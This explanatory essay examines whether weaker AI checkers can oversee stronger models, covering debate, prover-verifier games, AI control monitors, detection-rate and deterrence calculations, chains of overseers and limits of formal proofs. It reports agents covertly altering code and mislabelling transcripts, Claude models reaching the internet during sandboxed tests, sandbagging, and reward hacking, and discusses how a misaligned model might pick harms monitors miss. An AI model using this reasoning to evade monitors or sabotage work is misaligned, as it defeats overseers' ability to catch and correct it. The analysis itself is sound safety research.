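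Accuracy rose even though the judge was rejecting more right answers. This is possible because training depends on how answers compare with one another. Suppose a judge used to approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques cut these figures to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but its approval is a better sign that an answer is right, because the ratio of the two approval rates has risen from 2.25 to 4. A judge that makes more errors can therefore still make the generator more accurate, as long as it approves right answers more often than wrong ones after the critiques.

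More debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With one critique, the critic mostly bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. When the generator could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer, and the generator became almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge and one critique. Guan and Hou had less success with a different kind of debate. In *When Debate Fails*, they trained models to play a prover-estimator game, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play.

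The judge also limits how much an honest critic can achieve. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed generator. A critic trained only to say whether a solution was right learned to do so fairly well, but one trained to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade.

The rules of the main experiment made the judge's task harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. A judge that accepted a criticism might then have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was wrong, which removes part of the advantage of debate.

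### Training for work that is easy to check

Developers can also train the generator to write solutions that a weak checker can follow. Prover-verifier games, introduced in 2021, do this by having a prover model try to convince a weaker verifier model. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these games have served mainly as a training method.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why such training might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to answer school mathematics problems correctly, with no reward for clarity. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

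In the prover-verifier game, the prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, with an answer key to show which are correct, and a new round begins. In the main example, pretraining the prover took about a thousand times as much computation as pretraining the verifier.

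Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people became faster and better at checking its solutions, although the only verifier used in training was a model. A verifier ten times smaller than the prover led to weak and unclear provers, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

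The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy by using two models. One trains only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a verifier can check them, without changing the answers. In their test with small open models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

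As with proofs in Lean, the generator does extra work so that a much less capable checker can judge the result. But Lean applies fixed rules, whereas the verifier in these games is a neural network that has learned to resist the tricks used against it so far.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary training with a reward model does. They ran each round until accuracy fell below 20%, then retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the solutions that had fooled it. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds, and eventually some verifiers lasted all 8,000 training steps without one. Retraining a checker can therefore delay the collapse considerably, but each retraining needed an answer key to show which of the convincing solutions were wrong.

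## AI control: a weaker trusted model watching a stronger one

Developers train a generator against a judge in the hope that the generator will learn to do what they want. AI control, which Shah and colleagues call a second line of defence, is for cases where it doesn't. They suggest that developers may want to avoid training the generator on the monitor's verdicts, because it could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Developers would then use the monitor mainly to decide whether the work goes ahead.

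When developers use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one, the objection raises two questions. If the weaker model can tell that the stronger one's work is safe, why use the stronger one? If it can't, what does its approval mean?

The first question treats safe work and good work as the same thing. A model that can recognise harmless work can probably produce some, so R2 is close to true here, but harmless work may be useless. A company uses the stronger model because its programs run faster or its research is better. Similarly, a museum that hires a restorer to repair a painting can have a guard check that the restorer doesn't leave with it, even if the guard couldn't do the repair.

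The second question is harder. If the restorer applied a varnish that would ruin the painting in ten years, the guard would see only a restorer applying varnish. Defenders of AI control can give several reasons why a weak checker's approval is still worth something, but each reason assumes something about how visible the harm is or how many attempts it takes.

### Noticing harm without judging quality

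A checker that only has to notice harm can sometimes ignore most of what makes the work difficult. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a check, which followed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

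The search could work without anyone judging how well the models had done their tasks, because the harm required an internet connection and a network address is just as easy to recognize in good work as in bad. Even so, an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the incidents, which happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to detect it before the action takes effect.

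Other harms are much harder to separate from the quality of the work:

| Harm | What the checker has to notice | How much of the work it has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a company's backups | A command that deletes them | Very little |
| Sending customer data to an outsider | Data going to an unfamiliar address | Very little |
| Leaving a security hole in a program | The hole | Often a large part of the program |
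| Doing worse safety research than the model could | That better research was possible | Nearly all of it |

The last of these is a form of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger of catastrophe from the company's own models, treats widespread sandbagging separately from other reversible threats. That makes sense because the harm is lower-quality work, so a checker can't notice the harm without judging the work's quality.

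The checker still wouldn't have to be able to do the better research, so R2 could be false even in this case. But it would have to recognise when a more capable model's work falls short, and Zhou and colleagues found that checkers miss far more of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's.

### Information the generator can't shape

R2 compares what two models can do, but a checker may also have better evidence. Suppose a generator reports that it has tested a program, but the computer's records contain no trace of the test. A much weaker model could see that the report is false. The museum's guard has the same advantage if the museum keeps a list of its paintings.

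In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the evidence left by complex misaligned actions generally included some combination of the model's written reasoning, its choice of actions and indirect evidence such as system logs. The model produces the written reasoning itself, and Anthropic did not expect Opus 4 to reveal everything that went into its reasoning. A log is better evidence if other software keeps it and the model being checked can't alter it.

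In practice, much monitoring relies on text the generator itself writes. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one frontier model (one of the most capable available) review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Such a monitor understands more than a weaker model would, but developers may have less reason to trust it, and it may share the generator's errors.

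Independent records help only if the harm leaves a trace in them. A log can show that a model changed a line of a program and when, but somebody still has to work out whether the new line is wrong. Logs are therefore more useful for catching a deleted backup than a badly designed experiment.

### Rejecting work the checker can't follow

A weak checker can also reject anything it doesn't understand. Christiano gave a similar answer to the borderline sand pile, but in that case he could ask for a taller pile. Some tasks have no simpler solution that a weak checker could follow, so under this rule they would not get done.

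To see how large that loss can be, suppose 70% of a company's tasks are easy and 30% are hard, and the weaker model can follow the stronger one's work only on the easy tasks. If the company rejects all the work on the hard tasks, the success rates might be as follows.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Stronger model, unchecked | 95% | 70% | 87.5% |
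| Stronger model, with work on hard tasks rejected | 95% | 0% | 66.5% |

The company does better than it would with the weaker model alone, so the redundancy claim is false here. But the stronger model's advantage has shrunk from 28.5 percentage points to 7.5, because most of it was on the hard tasks, where the checker didn't help.

Under this rule, the stronger model is worth using only for work that the weaker one can follow but couldn't have done. If no such work existed, the redundancy claim would be true. But there are examples of it, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash picking out GPT-5.5's better attempts at tasks far beyond Flash's own ability, though GPT-5.5 was not trying to mislead it.

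The rule assumes that the checker knows when it has failed to follow something. This is doubtful when the generator is dishonest, because its work may look simpler than it is, like Wentworth's pile of sand with a bucket inside. The rule also assumes that the company will keep accepting the loss of useful work that the checker rejects. Managers can see that loss, but they rarely see the harm that a rejection prevented, so they will be tempted to relax the rule.

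Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become more difficult as the capability gap between the overseer and the system widens. If a company kept the same checker while its generators improved, the checker could probably follow less and less of their best work.

### How many attempts the harm takes

As with the auditor and the bookkeeper, a checker that misses most harmful actions can still be useful if the harm takes many of them. Suppose it detects each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, and the company withdraws the generator the first time. Just as guess and check takes 1/p tries on average, the first detection comes on average at attempt number 1/d. The attempts before it get through, so their average number is

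$$\frac{1}{d} - 1$$

| Chance of detecting each attempt | Average number that get through first | Chance that a single attempt gets through | Chance that 20 in a row get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% | 1 in 10^20 |

If the harm takes only one attempt, even the best of these checkers fails one time in ten.

In its 2026 report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from most reversible threats inside the company would probably be prevented. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, that the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that the company would then probably stop the harm. Each step is plausible, but the argument needs all four. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all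 four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose a checker catches 20% of harmful actions because it always recognises one kind in five and never recognises the others. If a generator keeps repeating one kind of action, chosen at random, the chance that all 20 attempts get through is 80%, compared with 1.2% if the attempts were independent. Developers who know only the average detection rate can't tell these two cases apart.

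Detection might also deter a generator from trying at all. Let G be what a successful attempt is worth to the generator and L what it loses if the checker catches it. An attempt has a positive expected value when (1 − d)G is greater than dL, so detection deters a generator that reasons this way if

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the model would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a detection rate just above 20% is enough to deter it. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the rate has to exceed 90%. If the company is going to replace the model next month anyway, the model may have almost nothing to lose, in which case almost no detection rate would deter it.

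This reasoning applies only to a generator that weighs consequences and can roughly estimate its chance of being caught. Developers can't assume that their model does either. A model that does both would also have reason to choose the harms that the checker is worst at detecting, so the average detection rate would overstate the chance of catching it.

### Harm that looks like an ordinary mistake

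All of these replies are weaker when deliberate harm looks like a mistake. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A careless labeller could have produced the same wrong labels.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, whereas a system that makes a mistake doesn't know it is causing harm. The resulting work may be identical in both cases, and a checker can block a fault without deciding whether it came from misalignment or a mistake. But the argument from repeated attempts assumed that the company would withdraw the generator after the first detection, which no company does because of one mislabelled transcript.

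Suppose a generator makes 50 honest errors and one deliberate one in every 1,000 pieces of work, and the checker finds half of all errors. The company corrects those and keeps using the generator. On average, one deliberate error gets through for every 2,000 pieces of work, however long this continues. In the table above, the same 50% detection rate would have let through a single attempt on average before the company put a stop to it. Detection also doesn't deter the generator if the only consequence is a correction.

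The company could look for an unusual number of errors instead. But suppose 5% of honest work contains errors and sabotage raises this to 6%. The company would have to check about 3,100 pieces of work thoroughly to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would also have to know the honest error rate in advance, which is difficult with a new model. That might be feasible for small programs, but the most worrying cases involve work that takes an expert days to check.

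A single mistake by the checker can also be enough to allow serious harm. In its 2025 report, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable and hidden execution, but less against harms that a single action could cause. Developers can respond by limiting what any one action can do, so that serious harm takes several actions. Where they can't, the checker has to be nearly perfect on that action or reject it whenever in doubt, which again blocks useful work.

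### What a clean record is worth

Repeated attempts also matter when deciding whether to trust a generator in the first place. In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable on complex tasks to sabotage them without failing visibly. The company thought it would have noticed if the model had tended to try. This argument depends at least as much on the generator's weakness as on the checker's skill, and Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might defeat many of its safeguards.

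The 2026 report has a similar argument at its centre, the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capabilities here are abilities to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Without that claim, the absence of any sign of serious misalignment would mean much less. Suppose a developer begins with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that monitoring would reveal this with probability d. If monitoring finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the suspicion should fall to

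$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}$$

With d at 90% this is 1.1%, but with d at 20% it is 8.2%, hardly lower than before. So approval from a fallible checker is still evidence, but its strength depends on a detection rate that developers have to estimate for a generator that may be trying to deceive them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this part of Anthropic's case for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards or to its alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring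 was weaker than the published evidence suggested. (The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.)

The low risk is therefore weak evidence for AI control as an answer to the objection. If a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm its monitor is meant to prevent, the monitor's perfect record shows little about how well it works. More capable models would no longer be limited in this way, and the checkers would have to prevent the harm instead. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

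## Who checks the checker: how a chain of checks ends

A developer who relies on a monitor has to estimate how much it misses, and then somebody has to check the estimate. The regress argument generalizes this problem. A lesser checker makes errors (S1), and finding them takes another checker, which has the same problem (S2). So the chain of checks either never ends or ends in something nobody has checked (S3).

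### Three ways a chain can go

Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years about similar chains made of reasons for beliefs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, imagine someone who believes there is a poisonous snake under the bed because a neighbour said one had escaped from the zoo. The neighbour heard this from the police, the police from the zoo's director, and the director from the curator of the reptile house. Each report is a good reason only if there is a good reason to believe it.

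Scholars trace the argument to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. Someone who has to keep giving reasons for a belief can go on forever, return to a reason they have already given, or stop at one they can't support. The sceptics thought none of these would justify the belief. They argued that stopping at a particular reason is arbitrary unless the person can say why they stopped there, and saying why means giving another reason.

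Philosophers have defended each outcome. Aristotle argued that some starting points need no proof, a position now called foundationalism. In the twentieth century, coherentists defended a more refined version of the circle, in which beliefs gain support by fitting together in a system. Infinitists accept the endless chain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, their view attracted much interest only in the early twenty-first century.

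S3 mentions the endless chain and the stopping point but leaves out the circle, which is easy to build with language models. Two models that grade each other form one. So do the answers in a majority vote, since each answer counts as support for the others. Coherentists defend the circle by arguing that agreement is evidence, and it is good evidence if the parties are unlikely to agree by accident. If two checkers each approve 10% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, both approve only 1% of them. If their errors are identical, both approve the same 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

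The sceptics also asked for more than most developers need. They denied that anyone could know about the snake, but they thought it sensible to act on the neighbour's word. A developer usually wants an error rate low enough for the job, and a chain of checks can achieve that even if it falls short of proof.

### Checks that add up and checks that don't

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and each check catches 90% of the errors that reach it. One check leaves 10 errors, two leave 1, and three leave 0.1 on average, or about one error in every ten batches of 1,000. S2 is true of every check in this chain, and S3 is true of the chain, because nobody checks the third check. But neither matters much, because each extra check removes 90% of the remaining errors.

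Now suppose that 20 of the 100 errors are invisible to every check, perhaps because all of them read the customer's dates with the month first. Each check still catches 90% of the other 80 errors that reach it. After n checks, the number left is

$$20 + 80 \times 0.1^{n}$$

| Number of checks | Errors left if all 100 are visible | Errors left if 20 are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 28 |
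| 2 | 1 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 20.08 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 20.00 |

Adding checks also means rejecting more correct outputs. If each check rejects 5% of them, three checks reject about 128 of the 900 correct outputs.

Measuring each check separately doesn't reveal that the checks miss many of the same errors. With an answer key, a developer would find that each check, used alone, catches 72 of the 100 errors. Three independent checks of that quality would leave about 2.2 errors (100 × 0.28³), but these three leave 20.

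Comparing the checks with one another doesn't reveal the errors they all miss either. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, returning it, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. A developer could estimate the number of errors in the same way, from the overlap between two checks. If each check finds 72 errors and about 65 of them are found by both, the estimated total is 72 × 72 / 64.8 = 80. This estimate leaves out the 20 invisible errors because neither check can ever catch them. Only evidence from outside the checks could show that they exist.

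### Mistakes that models share

How often models fail together is therefore the main empirical question about S2. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) studied it with four models from three companies. Each model had to sort conditions from rules that an AI agent must obey in a field such as finance. The task was to separate conditions that a few lines of code can check, such as keeping logs for twenty-four months, from those that need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate.

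On European and American regulations, the four models made different mistakes. GPT-4o was the most cautious about calling a condition checkable, and Llama-3.1-70B was the least. Requiring all four to agree was therefore a good filter, and 97% of the conditions they all called checkable were checkable. On a set of rules written for an AI agent, only 83% of such conditions were. These rules named data fields such as "customer_consent_logged", which made them look mechanical, and all four models leaned towards calling them checkable.

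Independence would have given a much better result. On the agent's rules, the four models wrongly called 71%, 62%, 46% and 29% of the judgement conditions checkable. If those mistakes had been independent, all four would have made the same one on

$$0.71 \times 0.62 \times 0.46 \times 0.29 \approx 6\%$$

of the 24 judgement conditions, which is one or two. Rhodes's other figures imply that it was about seven. So almost every time the most careful model on these rules made this mistake, the other three made it as well.

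The numbers are small and most of the models are old. A language model also supplied the correct labels for the real rules. If that model made the same mistakes, the shared errors could be more common than Rhodes measured.

Rhodes first planned to confirm the filtered conditions with a reference judge, another language model. Across groups of conditions, agreement with this judge ranged from 30% to 77%, but the share that code could really check hardly changed. Using the judge was circular again, so Rhodes replaced it with a test that runs the code for each check. To pass, the code has to read data that the agent can't write, change its verdict when the researcher changes the data, and keep its verdict when the researcher only rewords the record.

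Models also favour their own work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, cites earlier research in which a model evaluating outputs recognised its own and scored them higher than other models'. This bias does most harm when the model's own work is worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a company asked a model with this bias to compare its own work with an employee's, the model might choose its own even if it was worse. Using a model from another company as the judge would reduce this problem, but that model could still make some of the same mistakes, as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did on share prices.

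### How many true labels a judge can save

To measure a checker's errors, a developer needs true labels, meaning verdicts the developer trusts, usually from human experts. These are expensive, so developers would like a model to supply most of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

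The theorem is about estimating how often a model is right. A judge can mark a huge number of answers cheaply, but its approval rate may be too high or too low. The standard remedy is to have experts mark a random sample of those answers, measure how far off the judge is on that sample, and correct its overall approval rate. Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this method needs to reach a given precision, compared with using experts alone.

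Suppose a new model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The most useful judge of this kind rejects every wrong answer, so all its errors consist of rejecting right ones. It rejects 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly. This narrows things down a good deal, because every wrong answer is now in that fifth. But experts still have to find out what share of the fifth is really wrong, and a share near one half is the hardest to estimate. With n expert labels, the variance of the estimate (the usual measure of imprecision) is

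$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n} = \frac{0.09}{n} \quad \text{without the judge,} \qquad \frac{0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n} = \frac{0.05}{n} \quad \text{with it.}$$

So 1,000 labels with the judge are worth 1,800 without it. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, 1,000 labels would be worth 1,980. Dorner and colleagues show that the ratio is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² can't exceed one half, which gives the factor of two. More verdicts from the judge don't help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

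Most judges of the same accuracy save fewer labels. A judge that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time in this example, but it would save none. A judge's rate of agreement with experts doesn't by itself show how many labels it will save, though developers often defend a judge by quoting that rate.

Relying on the judge alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Each additional correct answer disagrees with the key and counts as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, even though B is more accurate.

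Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, where judges compare chatbots' responses. The factor stayed below two, and on MMLU often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below two for the strongest models. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%, equivalent to saving a third of the labels.

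The limit is much looser when the judge is better at its task than the model is at its own. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the factor can be as large as 2/ε, so a judge that erred a tenth as often could in principle reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of 20. An easy check therefore weakens the regress claim as well as the redundancy claim. But developers most need true labels for new models that may be better than any available judge, and for those models they would still need at least half as many true labels as they would without the judge.

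### Chains of overseers

Oversight can proceed in small steps so that no overseer has to judge a far stronger model. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early version, recursive reward modelling, in which developers use increasingly capable reward models to help train increasingly powerful systems.

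Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to hold. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and voting.
- **Debate.** A judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor code.** The opponent hides a malicious function in a program, and the overseer has to spot it.
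- **Wargames.** An AI at an imaginary company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates and decides the outcome.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures skill on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. It calculates the chance that a chain would succeed if the final model were 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer. With the best number of steps, the chance was 9.4% in the wargames, 10.0% for backdoor code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that tossed a coin would be right half the time.

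Smaller steps make each check more likely to succeed, but the chain works only if every check succeeds. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and that overseeing is easier, so an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. Engels and colleagues' formulas then give these results.

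| Steps in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best here, because beyond that the harm from extra steps outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the opponent has the advantage when both models are equally capable, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is generally best.

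In a chain of overseers, one failure is enough to lose control, because a flawed model that gets past its overseer then oversees the next model. Developers would therefore have to succeed with every generation. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success and any failure was permanent, the chance of still being in control would fall below one half after seven generations. The three checks on 1,000 outputs didn't have this problem, because an error got through only if every check missed it, so adding checks could only reduce the errors.

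The percentages from the four games are rough. Engels and colleagues only had models play single steps, then calculated the results of longer chains by assuming that the steps are independent. They note that dependence between steps could make the errors better or worse. The models were from 2025 or earlier and played the opponent because they were instructed to, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Other cases still require knowing whether extra ability helps the overseer or the evader more at the given task. It helped the evader more in backdoor code, where more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, although those backdoors were no harder to detect.

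### A checker for the checker's findings

A developer can also use one model to check another checker's reports. Anthropic's code reviewer includes such a step to filter out false alarms. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, and that the first checker flags 90 of those errors along with 90 of the 900 correct outputs. A second checker examines the 180 flags and confirms 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms.

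| | Real errors reported | False alarms reported | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker alone | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| After the second checker | 81 | 9 | 19 |

The share of reports that are right rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of missed errors nearly doubles, because the second checker dismisses nine real errors and is never shown the ten that the first one missed. This trade is often good for busy programmers but wrong for safety, where missed errors matter most. For safety, the second checker should examine what the first one approved.

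Training the second checker doesn't avoid the regress. Developers need examples in which they know whether the first checker was right, and they can't know that without knowing whether the work was right. They therefore still need a source of true labels for the work.

### Proofs as a stopping point

A proof checker, such as the small core of Lean, is the strongest candidate for ending a chain. Kleppmann points out that a proof checker's code is itself verified. That verification presumably relied on some other tool, so this is still a stopping point in Agrippa's sense. But it is a good place to stop because the remaining code is short, people can read it, and it does the same simple job in every proof.

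Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) gives the length of the proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. People don't need to read the proofs, which would be too long for anyone to read at either length.

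The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 of these tests. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

Several things remain for people to trust or check:

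- **The model of the computer.** The proofs describe programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. A real machine could differ from the model.
- **The entry points.** Each proof starts from a particular test. Code that the test never runs is outside the proof.
- **The property.** The proofs show that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). They don't show that its results are right.

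Researchers can shorten this list. Programmers usually trust the compiler, but compilers have bugs, so a proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program. Anthropic's proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. The point where the checks stop can therefore move, because one project can prove something that another had to trust, as long as the new proof relies on less than the old one did.

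The choice of property is harder to deal with. A payroll program could wrongly read every date with the month first and still never crash. A proof that it never crashes would be correct but would not rule out the mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such mistakes, which break unwritten rules for how software should behave and rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect. To prevent them with a proof, somebody would have to write the rules down.

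### Does the statement say what people meant?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the actual program or whether the specification matches what people want. Both work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in these problems seeming difficult, but they give concrete examples.

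In one case, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database system Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the general method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on following the rules of the formal language but only about 46% on matching the real code.

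In another example, a model that translates mathematics into Lean was given a deliberately false algebraic step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Lean would be right to accept the proof, because the error was in the translation and not in the proof.

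Such errors seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both percentages are shares of all the statements, about a third of those Lean accepted were unfaithful. Asking another model to compare the statement with the original helps only partly. In a study of program specifications written by models, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

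Training could make this worse. An agent rewarded for completing proofs can earn the reward by weakening the statement until it is easy to prove. This reward hacking works even with a perfect proof checker, so making the checker more reliable wouldn't prevent it. Yin similarly argues that when Lean checks each step of a model's reasoning, the blind spot moves to the statements, which the model still writes.

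There are better ways to connect a formal model with a program than asking a language model to write the formal model. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a translator that follows fixed rules, ideally one proved correct. Where no such translator is available, developers can run the formal model and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. Neither method settles what the program ought to do. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several processes is correct, for instance, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what should happen if the computer runs out of memory.

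The distinction matters less for finding bugs. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some software into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of corrections. A wrong translation wastes some time there, because people can confirm each bug in the actual program. It does more damage when the result is a certificate that no bugs remain.

### Running the program, or the experiment

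Many chains of checks end when somebody runs the program. Yin gives a good reason for treating this differently from a second model's opinion. A language model that reads the code may repeat the writer's mistake, but the computer does whatever the code specifies, including the mistake, so running the program gives direct evidence of what it does.

Testing doesn't check the inputs that nobody tried. Yin compares it to solving an equation and substituting the answers back in. If the equation is x² = 4 and the proposed solution is 2, substitution confirms that 2 is correct but doesn't reveal that −2 is missing. More tests of the same kind make a wrong answer less likely, but they don't show that the list of solutions is complete. Somebody also has to know what the output should be. A crash is plainly wrong, but nobody can tell whether a salary of £2,417 is wrong without knowing what the employee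 is owed.

Checks on scientific claims end in experiments and measurements, which are also fallible. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and an experiment confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. It will confirm about 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones, so only 14% of those confirmed are true. Repeating the experiment on the confirmed hypotheses raises the share to 72%, and a third round raises it to 98%, but by then about half of the true hypotheses have failed a test.

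Replication works here because the errors come from chance and are independent from one run to the next. A faulty instrument or a badly designed comparison would produce the same false result every time, like the 20 invisible errors. In that case, a different kind of experiment helps more than another repetition. Experiments may also take years, as they would for the diet of bison and broccoli, so a developer who needs a verdict today has to use something else.

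### People at the end of the chain

Most of the remaining chains end with people, but a human judge isn't always a good place to stop, because human labels vary a great deal in quality. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem applies to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. If the workers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model, their labels are worth little compared with true ones. As models improve, a typical person's verdict will be the weakest check in the chain on more tasks.

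People have a stronger claim when the question is what they want. If a customer says that dates should have the day first, nobody needs to check further that this is the right format for that customer. This is close to Aristotle's idea of a starting point for which it makes no sense to demand a proof. But this holds only for what the customer has thought about. They may never have considered what should happen to an employee who changes jobs mid-month, and may be unhappy with the result of their own instructions.

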